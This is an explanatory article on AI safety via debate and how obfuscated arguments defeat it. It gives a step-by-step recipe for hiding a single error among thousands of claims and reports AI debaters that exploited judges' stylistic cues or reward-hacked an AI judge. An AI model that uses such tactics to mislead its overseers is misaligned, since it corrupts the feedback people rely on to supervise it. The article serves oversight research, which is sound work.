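# What AI debate still guarantees when arguments can be obfuscated

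## How debate is meant to work and how an obfuscated argument defeats it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers can then train the systems on the verdicts, which makes winning strategies more common. If honesty wins, training should produce honest systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than the people giving it.

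The proposal included a theorem showing that, in an idealised version of the game, a judge with modest powers can get correct answers to enormously hard problems. Two years later, experiments with human debaters revealed a tactic that the idealisation had hidden. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion that both sides knew contained an error neither could locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the evidence a developer would need before relying on debate, treats it as the primary way for the method to fail.

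### The 2018 protocol

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that after enough training both would try to tell the truth, because they bet that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

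A debate can settle a big question in a few short statements because it follows a single line of argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One AI system, the author, submits a large change to a program, and another, the critic, claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step. The critic picks one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library behaves differently. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs another version of the library, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

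The judge can learn something about the whole program from that lookup only if the critic was good at choosing what to challenge. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained this on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021. One debater has a tree of claims and supporting claims in mind, and the critic works down it looking for a faulty leaf. If a capable critic ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident in the tree. The transcript alone proves little, because the judge has to assume that the critic would have pursued a worse flaw if there had been one.

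Counting primes illustrates the recursion. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice gives a total and her count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a thousand rounds a single number remains. Besides some addition and subtraction, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime, which is quick.

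To generalise this, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer problems in the class P. If one debater supplies a solution for it to check, it can answer problems in NP. If an opponent may then reply, Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply, and the judge can answer problems one step beyond NP. With polynomially many rounds, it can answer problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because one can write every PSPACE problem as a chain of "there is a move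 such that for every reply there is a move…", and a debate plays out that chain.

Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says it is tempting to infer from the theorem that humans could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that any such account should centre on learning.

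### Two guarantees and one assumption

In complexity theory, the guarantee that honesty wins has two parts, completeness and soundness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines them for a yes-or-no question on which Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Completeness means that when the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the right answer is no, an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to at most *s*, whatever she does. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them.

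Both conditions cover every question and every strategy an opponent might try. For soundness, this is the worst-case form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with soundness on average over a distribution of questions, under which lying can still be the better strategy on a small fraction of them.

The 2018 theorem proves both properties assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, so a real Bob could not know which half is wrong, and a real Alice could not compute the true total even if she were honest.

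*Writeup*, a progress report from early 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, shows how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose the debaters can count exactly over short intervals but only estimate over long ones, except that both know the true total for one long interval. Alice overstates that total by 1,000 and splits the excess evenly between the interval's two halves, where it falls within the error of the estimates. Bob knows the total is wrong but can only guess which half to challenge. Each guess excludes about half of the remaining excess, so after ten guesses almost none is left for him to find. If the debate runs much longer, it will probably end on a short interval that Alice has counted correctly, and Bob will lose.

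### Debates between people

Barnes and colleagues had people stand in for the AI systems. Debaters who understood physics argued over problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judges were not experts and had at most ten minutes per debate. The team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time. It first planned to compare judges' accuracy in debates with their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could be correct or incorrect. That baseline resembles what later experimenters call consultancy, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as a judge hearing a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. The team dropped the comparison because it wanted honesty to have an obvious, systematic advantage, which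 a statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown.

Free-form debates fell well short of the target. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or used "the iceberg" to mean ice plus trapped air in one place and ice alone in another. New rules dealt with much of this. Debaters had to break their arguments into separate claims and pursue one of them. They could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent from the moment of an earlier statement. AI systems make this possible, but human debaters could only imitate it. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, though again for debaters with unlimited computation.

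One kind of failure still occurred under the new rules. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

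In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally infeasible in some cases. The new observation was that dishonest debaters could create such cases on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest play.

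The evidence for this is weaker than its later influence might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it; they had constructed a number of these arguments and looked them over. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". In comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes said it was definitely plausible that her method does not work for arbitrary claims. Irving answered that the experiments since then had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Experienced debaters believed in the tactic, but there is no count of how often it succeeds.

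### How to build one

An example from cryptography shows the mechanism. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding the two primes is vastly harder. In Barnes and Christiano's imagined debate, the honest side argues that the number has smaller factors because a test shows it does, and defends the test with a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest side picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

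The example works if both claims concern only the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 and X lies below the number's square root. If the claims could concern either prime, the honest debater could identify a false claim wherever X fell, because one prime lies below the square root and the other above it. With the restriction, exactly one claim is false, and a debater who could always tell which could factor the number, since each correct choice halves the range and about 1,024 of them would identify the prime. The honest debater can reply only that one claim must be wrong, but the dishonest debater can say the same of the honest proof, claiming that some step is mistaken but that they cannot tell which.

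Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would actually defeat debate. The judge might well come to see that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so a competent opponent would have found any mistake. In her 2025 comments, Barnes attributed the difference to what the debaters know. They have mathematical concepts that let them see quickly whether a lemma is correct, but no comparable concepts for finding a factor.

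The physics arguments have no such giveaway, and they follow a general recipe. The debater starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer if granted, and must sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on whatever now needs defending. Each repetition leads either to a true claim, which is easy to defend, or to another false assumption to build on. The 50% likelihood protects a dishonest debater because knowing that the answer is wrong doesn't help an opponent work out which claim to attack.

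Formal logic makes the arithmetic exact. Let F be the false claim, and read P ⇒ Q as "if P then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. The dishonest debater picks a proposition A that everyone in the debate considers as likely true as false, and asserts:

- A
- A ⇒ F

Together, A and A ⇒ F imply F, which is false. If A is true, the error is A ⇒ F; if A is false, A ⇒ F holds and the error is the assertion of A. To defend A, the debater picks another even bet, B, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater picks an even bet C and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

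The same move splits any claim P into two claims, Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P, where Q is a new proposition. If P is true, both are true whatever Q is. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, because Q ⇒ P is true only when Q is false, and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P is true only when Q is true. Starting from a false claim, *k* levels of splitting therefore produce 2ᵏ leaves, exactly one of which is false. As long as each new proposition is equally likely to be true or false given the earlier ones, any particular leaf is the false one with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves, and twenty give more than a million. Even at ten levels, the strongest objection an honest debater can make to any leaf is that it has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

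A debater could locate the false leaf by knowing whether just *k* propositions are true, one per level, so the construction works only if there are enough relevant propositions that neither debater can settle. The formal version also looks suspicious, since hardly anyone arguing in good faith asserts (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It shows how thinly a single error can be spread through an argument, but not whether the resulting argument can pass for an honest one. The evidence on that question comes from the physics debates.

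*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, reaches a similar result in a different setting. The debaters have expertise that the judge lacks, but some questions are beyond them too. A dishonest debater builds a long chain of reasoning from answers to such questions, exactly one of them wrong, and the honest debater has to check every step. Recursion therefore doesn't reduce the work as intended, even in a debate only two levels deep.

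### What the judge sees

Judges can't learn to reject obfuscated arguments by how they look, because an honest debater defending a complicated truth produces very similar ones. When Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees for their physics problems, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The dishonest debater only had to say that there were probably errors somewhere in the tree, without identifying any. The widest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

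Small differences in the probability of each claim become large differences over a long argument. If all 30 claims in an argument must hold and their errors are independent, the argument has a 74% chance of being sound when each claim is 99% likely to be true, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely. A lay judge who cannot tell 96% from 99% on a point of physics cannot tell which of those totals applies. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step in the honest one.

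Other ways of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones also have problems. A judge might ask whether the argument matches how the debater reached the belief, but honest experts often reach an answer by intuition and have to build a different argument for an outsider. That argument may be long and complex, so length and complexity are no guide either. The best hope is to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, so that the failure to point one out counts as evidence for the argument. But an expert's only reason for believing this may be a feeling, gained from working on many problems, that one approach is cleaner than another, and debate is poorly suited to conveying that kind of knowledge.

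### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search through it would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This requires the argument to be either small enough to search or robust enough that only many errors together could make it fail. If it is small enough to search, the debaters could write it out in full for a checker to go through, without an elaborate debate.

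Debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. For a problem in MA, every true "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a fast checker that can toss coins accepts with probability above two thirds. When the answer is "no", the checker accepts any purported proof with probability below one third. The hope in 2018 was that debaters could support exponentially large arguments by exploring a small part of them, but MA covers only what a debater could write down in full.

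Barnes and Christiano thought this loss had caused serious problems in their human debates. Experts are justified in being 90% confident of many claims that they can't prove to a layperson with that much confidence, in reasonable time, using steps the layperson can check. This gap may be larger for an AI system that has learned its own concepts from data.

The judge's rule determines whether an obfuscated argument breaks soundness or completeness. In the 2019 experiments, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Under that rule an obfuscated argument wins, so soundness fails. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can keep soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but then also rejects honest arguments that look the same. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, restore part of the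 original guarantees under further assumptions. The recursive debate of 2018 loses worst-case soundness when the debaters have limited computing power and the judge accepts unrefuted arguments.

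## Whether an obfuscated argument misleads the judge or only leaves the judge uninformed

An obfuscated argument can damage a debate in two ways. It can leave the judge with no new information, in which case the judge should keep their prior beliefs. True claims then go unsupported, which is a failure of completeness. It can also mislead the judge into becoming more confident of the false answer than before the debate, a failure of soundness because false claims get accepted. Researchers have not always distinguished between the two. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Jacob Pfau implied that most people who knew about obfuscation had not thought of it as a problem for completeness alone.

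### Bayes' rule and what the judge sees

Let E stand for everything the judge sees, including the arguments, the objections and the results of any checks. By Bayes' rule, E should change the odds that a claim is true as follows:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × P(E | claim true) ÷ P(E | claim false)

Here P(E | claim true) is the probability that the judge would see E if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio is this probability divided by the probability of seeing E if the claim were false. Information is erased when E is equally likely either way, because the ratio is then 1 and the odds don't change.

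The judge has to estimate both probabilities, though, and will often have little idea how likely a false claim is to come with an argument this good. A judge who thinks it very unlikely will multiply the odds by a large number. If false claims come with such arguments nearly every time, that judge will be confident for no good reason. Misdirection comes from this gap between the ratio the judge uses and the true ratio. A judge who uses the true ratio will still sometimes move towards a false answer through bad luck, but about 80% of the claims that judge considers 80% likely will be true.

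### An argument of 1,024 steps

The argument with ten levels of splitting has 1,024 steps, which include exactly one error if the claim is false and none if it is true. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident in the claim, picks 20 steps at random, checks each one correctly and finds no error.

If the claim is true, the 20 checks were certain to find no error. If the claim is false, the chance that they missed the bad step is 1,004 in 1,024, or about 98%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.02, and a judge who knows how the argument is built raises their confidence in the claim from 50% to about 50.5%. To reach 90%, that judge would have to check about 910 of the 1,024 steps without finding an error.

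Another judge expects a tenth of the steps in any false argument to be bad. On that assumption a false argument would survive 20 checks only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the likelihood ratio is about 8 and the judge moves to about 89%. Both judges read the same transcript and checked the same steps correctly. They differ only in what they expect a false argument to look like, and the result is very sensitive to that expectation:

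| What the judge expects of a false argument | Chance that it survives 20 checks | Judge's probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One bad step in 1,024 | 98% | 50.5% |
| 1% of steps bad | 82% | 55% |
| 5% of steps bad | 36% | 74% |
| 10% of steps bad | 12% | 89% |
| 20% of steps bad | 1% | 99% |

If a judge checks 20 steps in each of 1,000 such arguments, half of them for true claims, the checks will expose about 10 of the 500 arguments for false claims. A judge who expects 10% of the steps in an argument for a false claim to be bad will then give each of the remaining 990 claims an 89% chance of being true, although about 490 of them are false. More checking makes the overconfidence worse. After 44 clean checks, this judge would be 99% sure of a claim when the evidence supports only 51%.

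A judge might have learned to expect 10% bad steps in false arguments because the false arguments in practice debates contained that many. The judge would have been well calibrated in those debates, but the expectation fails once a debater starts obfuscating. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, about debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a plan that faces this risk. Researchers would train judges extensively on questions with checkable answers, then use them in harder and less familiar domains. Bowman called it an open question whether the training would carry over.

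### When nobody finds a flaw

In most forms of debate, the opponent looks for errors, and the judge draws a conclusion from the opponent's failure to find any. Barnes described such a case to Filan. One copy of a model proposes a plan, and a second copy objects that the plan would give the model a lot of power. If the second copy cannot substantiate the objection and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge accepts the plan.

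*Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021) supports this kind of inference by comparing debate to the board game Go. If two sufficiently strong players play out a game from some position, the result is good evidence about all the games they might have played instead, because if one of those games had refuted the winner's moves, the loser would have played it.

In a debate, the strength of the evidence from an opponent's failure to show a flaw depends on *q*, the probability that the opponent would show a flaw if there were one. A sound argument has no flaw to show, so this failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *q*) in favor of the argument being sound. If *q* is 90%, a judge who started at 50% should move to 91%. If the opponent can only guess at one of 1,024 steps, *q* is about 0.1% and the judge should hardly move at all. Obfuscation sharply lowers *q*, but the debate looks the same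 to the judge. A judge who still assumes 90% is making the same mistake as one who expects a tenth of the steps to be bad.

Ngo knew of the 2020 result but was not much discouraged by it, in effect because he expected *q* to be higher in the cases that matter. The physics problems were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a problem one way often can't evaluate other ways of solving it. Good physicists might need only a few weeks' practice to refute the misleading arguments. On this view, the experiments provide little evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. This criticism is fair, but it leaves open how many of the questions people would want to ask advanced AI systems are about subjects the debaters know that well.

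Ngo also pointed out that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. This seems the more important point, because a successful prediction is evidence that the judge can use without checking the argument. In the debate about water squirting from two pipes, a judge who could watch the water would not need anyone to find the flaw in the argument from Bernoulli's principle. He expected predictions to help especially with harmful actions, because the consequences of those actions are verifiable. But a prediction helps only if someone can test it before the harm is done.

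### The case that obfuscation only erases information

There is a simple argument that obfuscation need never mislead anyone:

1. A true claim with a long argument and a false claim with an obfuscated argument produce transcripts that look alike.
2. The judge knows that they look alike.
3. The judge does not have to pick a side.
4. Therefore the judge stays near the prior and gives no verdict, and the dishonest debater gets nothing better than a stalemate.

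The conclusion does follow, more or less, but each of the premises can fail.

The physics debates give some support to the claim that the transcripts look alike. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed a pattern in their argument tree for a problem about a ball attached to a pole. The honest debater's probabilities were the ones a person would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false and spread their doubt evenly over the parts. The honest debater's knowledge of physics therefore gave the judge no useful information below the top-level claim.

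But the likelihood ratio also depends on how often each kind of debater uses such an argument, which can differ even when the arguments' content is similar. Suppose that honest debaters need a 1,024-step argument for 20% of true claims and dishonest debaters use one for 80% of false claims. Then seeing a long argument is evidence against the claim, and a judge who knows these figures should lower their probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 20%, even after checking 20 steps and finding no flaw. That judge would be well calibrated but would still move away from the truth on every true claim that needed a long argument. Seeing a long argument gives the judge no information about the claim only if true and false claims come with long arguments equally often.

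### What the judge knows about false arguments

It is harder to defend the premise that the judge knows how alike the transcripts are. Experts have been wrong about this without any AI system trying to fool them; Barnes and Christiano mention that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. They also give three reasons why an honest debater may fail to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw: the opponent would not have found one, the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or the honest debater knows but can't explain why. A judge can't tell from the transcript which of these applies, and each calls for a different value of *q*.

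Training makes the problem worse, because it can search for the judge's mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in a comment under Ngo's post. A judge's rating of an argument is the argument's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an argument rated 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average. If the error has ten times the variance, an argument rated 11 points above average is on average only 1 point better. In both cases, a higher rating still indicates a better argument, but by less than the rating suggests. However, a judge's errors are probably larger for some kinds of argument than for others, and a strong search for high ratings will favor those kinds.

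In the 1,024-step example, a judge who expects a tenth of the steps in a false argument to be bad should not expect that estimate to stay accurate for long. If training rewards winning, it will favour false arguments with fewer bad steps than the judge expects. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that debate would eventually fail in this way, but hoped people would first use it to find a more scalable solution. He said he had no strong intuitions about whether that hope was justified.

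Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a small instance of a debater learning to exploit a judge. AI debaters argued over questions about stories that the judge, also an AI model, could not read in full. In early runs, only the debater was learning, and it found a stylistic cue that swayed the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would first grant that the right answer might seem correct at first glance, then say that a closer look favoured the other answer. A judge that knew of this habit should have treated the phrase as evidence against the answer being defended. The trick stopped being an issue once Anthropic trained the judge in parallel on the correct answers. This remedy is not available for the questions that people need debate for, because their correct answers are not known.

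*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the same pattern on a larger scale (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). When the researchers trained a single model on an AI judge's rewards for mathematics answers, the rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. A judge who was merely uninformed would not have given ever higher rewards to worse answers. Training with debate could mitigate this problem. Both results show that a judge can be wrong about what false arguments look like and that training can exploit those errors, but neither shows that obfuscated arguments in particular mislead judges.

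One way to limit this is to have the judge assess each step without seeing the rest. William_S, commenting on Ngo's post, suggested that this would prevent the exploitation Yudkowsky described, and compared it to a mathematical proof, whose individual steps don't have to become more complex when the theorem does. It should stop a debater from building up a misleading impression over a debate, but it does little against obfuscation, where the judge can be right about every step they check and still wrongly infer from them that the whole argument is sound.

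### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

Sometimes the honest debater knows that an argument is suspicious but the judge does not. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument "a bit fishy" because arguments from energy are generally simpler than mechanical ones, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looked like. A lay judge is in that second position on most subjects.

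In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, the reader who had examined the ball-and-pole tree suggested that an honest debater who can see that the opponent's arguments are obfuscated should start a debate about that. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the suspicion may rest on the kind of intuition that debate conveys poorly. A dishonest debater can succeed without fooling the expert, as long as the argument looks normal to the judge. The alternative offered in the reply was imitative generalisation, a proposal for getting what a model has learned from data into a form that people can assess.

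Suppose the honest debater persuades the judge in this second debate that neither side could locate an error in the argument if it had one. The judge then knows that *q* is close to zero, stops treating "no flaw found" as evidence and goes back to the prior. This is a real gain because the argument no longer misleads the judge, but the judge still doesn't know which answer is right.

To win the original question, the honest debater would also have to show that an error in their own argument would be easy to find. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes listed a protocol that could do this among two broad hopes for dealing with obfuscation. The protocol would distinguish debates in which the debaters could easily tell which branch of the argument contained a flaw from those in which they could not. Judges could then trust long, fragile arguments as long as the debaters had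 a quick way to find errors in them. She added that this would not cover everything a model knows, since some of it may have no argument that humans can understand. There is also a risk of regress, because a dishonest debater can claim that errors in their own argument would be easy to find and defend that claim with another long argument.

### Being made to choose

In the 2018 protocol the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose a judge who knows exactly how obfuscation works sees the same 1,000 arguments. This judge correctly gives each of the 990 claims whose arguments survive the checks a 50.5% chance of being true. Picking the likelier side each time means accepting all 990, of which 490 are false. The overconfident judge would give the same verdicts. Tossing a coin would produce about 495 errors instead of 490, so the judge's understanding of obfuscation makes almost no difference to the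 outcome.

A forced choice also makes the prior decisive. If only 400 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same judge would be about 40.5% confident in each claim after 20 clean checks and would reject all 1,000, including the 400 true ones. Whether the judge wrongly accepts false claims or wrongly rejects true ones then depends on what the judge believed before the debate.

A training reward that depends only on who wins has the same problem, because a dishonest debater gets as much for moving the judge to 50.5% as to 99%. In Anthropic's experiments, the reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so a debater who left the judge near 50% got almost nothing. Anthropic's plans for debate also let the judge leave a debate undecided, which it hoped would mitigate obfuscated arguments, but it left this option out of these experiments for simplicity.

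Allowing judges to leave a debate undecided helps only those who realise that they should. Bowman wanted judges to feel free to stay at 50% even when one debater had clearly performed better but had not made a comprehensive case. But an obfuscated argument looks like a comprehensive case, so the judge who is 89% confident sees no reason to hold back and will accept the claim under any rule that requires less than 89% confidence. In the study with human debaters that Bowman described, judges could stay at 50% and still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Those questions were about the plots of stories, and the errors may have had little to do with obfuscation, but they show that being allowed to stay undecided does not by itself prevent confident errors.

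Accuracy figures can hide whether a judge was misled or only uninformed. If half of all proposals are correct, a judge who accepts every proposal and a judge who tosses a coin are both right 50% of the time, but the first accepts twice as many false proposals. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran experiments on code, logic and mathematics and found that hearing only one adviser can make judges more likely to agree with the proposer. Because raw accuracy doesn't show the direction of the mistakes, they reported macro-F1, which scores the two kinds of verdict separately and then averages the scores. The judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.33, and the coin-tosser gets 0.5.

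### What an uninformed judge costs

Suppose all three premises hold, so the judge understands obfuscation, stays near the prior and doesn't have to choose. No one has deceived the judge, but the judge still gains little confidence in claims that are true.

Suppose that dishonest debaters once knew only how to produce arguments in which a tenth of the steps were bad. A judge who checked 20 steps of an argument for a true claim and found no errors would have been right to give the claim 89%. Once dishonest debaters learn to build arguments with a single bad step, the judge should give the same claim only 50.5%, even though the argument and the results of the checks are unchanged. A judge who needed 80% confidence to act would have acted on the claim before and now will not. The debate leaves the judge no worse off than the prior did, but it establishes much less than an honest debate could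 have before.

Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable. A draw may be enough for a dishonest debater who wants to keep the judge from learning something, such as that a plan is dangerous. A judge who thought the plan was probably safe before the debate and learns nothing from it will still think so afterward.

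*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers the possibility that every argument, including every true one, has a "pseudo-defeater", an objection that is wrong but at first convinces the judge. A judge who hears the pseudo-defeater but not the answer to it may end up below the prior on a true claim, which is worse than returning to the prior. The post links this to zero-sum scoring, which gives a debater who has begun dishonestly a reason to attack every honest argument, even with only a slim chance of success. The post's preferred alternative is a cumulative score that rewards honest concessions and gives a debater who lied earlier no reason to go on lying. Even then, honesty might not be the only stable strategy.

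## How confident judges are when they reach the wrong verdict

A misled judge and an uninformed judge can make the same number of mistakes, but the misled judge is more confident about them. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask judges how confident they are and compare their stated confidence with how often they are right. Several studies since 2023 have done this with human judges. Each found some confident errors, though none traced them to obfuscated arguments.

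### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a judge falls short of this is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort judgments by stated confidence into bins, often ten percentage points wide. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more judgments.

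The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gave a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Zero is a perfect score on both measures. A judge who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a judge decides 100 debates. In 40 of them the judge is 95% confident and picks the right answer 34 times (85%). In the other 60 the judge is 65% confident and right 45 times (75%). Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. The Brier score is about 0.17, and the six wrong answers at 95% confidence account for almost a third of it. Yet the judge's average confidence, 77%, is close to the overall accuracy of 79%, because overconfidence in the first group nearly cancels underconfidence in the second.

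A judge can have a low calibration error without knowing which claims are true. If half of all claims are true, a judge who always says 50% has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. In the example of the 1,024-step arguments, the judge who understood obfuscation would have about the same scores on the 990 claims that survived the checks. The judge who expected a tenth of the steps in a false argument to be bad would have a calibration error of about 0.39 and a Brier score of about 0.40, which is worse than if that judge had skipped the debates and always said 50%.

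### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Much of the evidence on human judges comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an experiment at New York University. In it, 19 people, most of them from the university's debate team, argued about and judged questions on science fiction stories. The debaters had the story and could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge had not read it and had to choose between two answers. On each turn the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. In 91% of debates the judge's initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge played little part.

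| Condition | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

When humans did the arguing, judges were more accurate and better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. With GPT-4, debate made no clear difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the wrong verdict 13% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% when a human consultant did.

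The figure of 0.11 for human debate combines errors in opposite directions. Judges were underconfident below 90% confidence and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Flawed questions may explain some of this shortfall, since a few were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

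The scoring rule gave judges a good reason to avoid overconfidence. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence would raise a judge's score by about 0.06 if they were right and lower it by about 2.3 if they were wrong. But the judges were paid by the hour, and their scores counted only towards a leaderboard.

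Under this rule, a judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges in human consultancy were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, and the penalty for length explains at most about 0.2 of that. Their confident mistakes cancelled out nearly everything they gained by being right. Judges in human debate did better, averaging −0.89.

In the experiment Bowman described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. They were wrong on about 16% of questions overall, so they were confident in roughly two in five of their errors. Bowman found this worrying because the judges were students who had come in for several hours a week over several months and had talked a lot about how to judge carefully.

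Michael and colleagues read the debates that judges got wrong and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Better debaters or more patient judges could have avoided most of these errors, because the honest debater could have quoted the evidence from the story. Only 4% of the tagged debates, or about one, were hard to follow even for an attentive judge.

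Michael and colleagues considered that on some questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge. They hoped that judges would then report that they were unsure, so that debate would "fail gracefully". This requires well-calibrated judges, but theirs were overconfident at the confidence levels where people would be likely to act on a verdict.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. They also had lower Brier scores in debate, where they tended to be underconfident. In one version, dropping every judgment below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%, so judges were wrong with at least 75% confidence on about 4% of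 all questions. The interface did not accept confidences above 95%, so this experiment could not have detected overconfidence above that level.

### Rhetoric that moves judges

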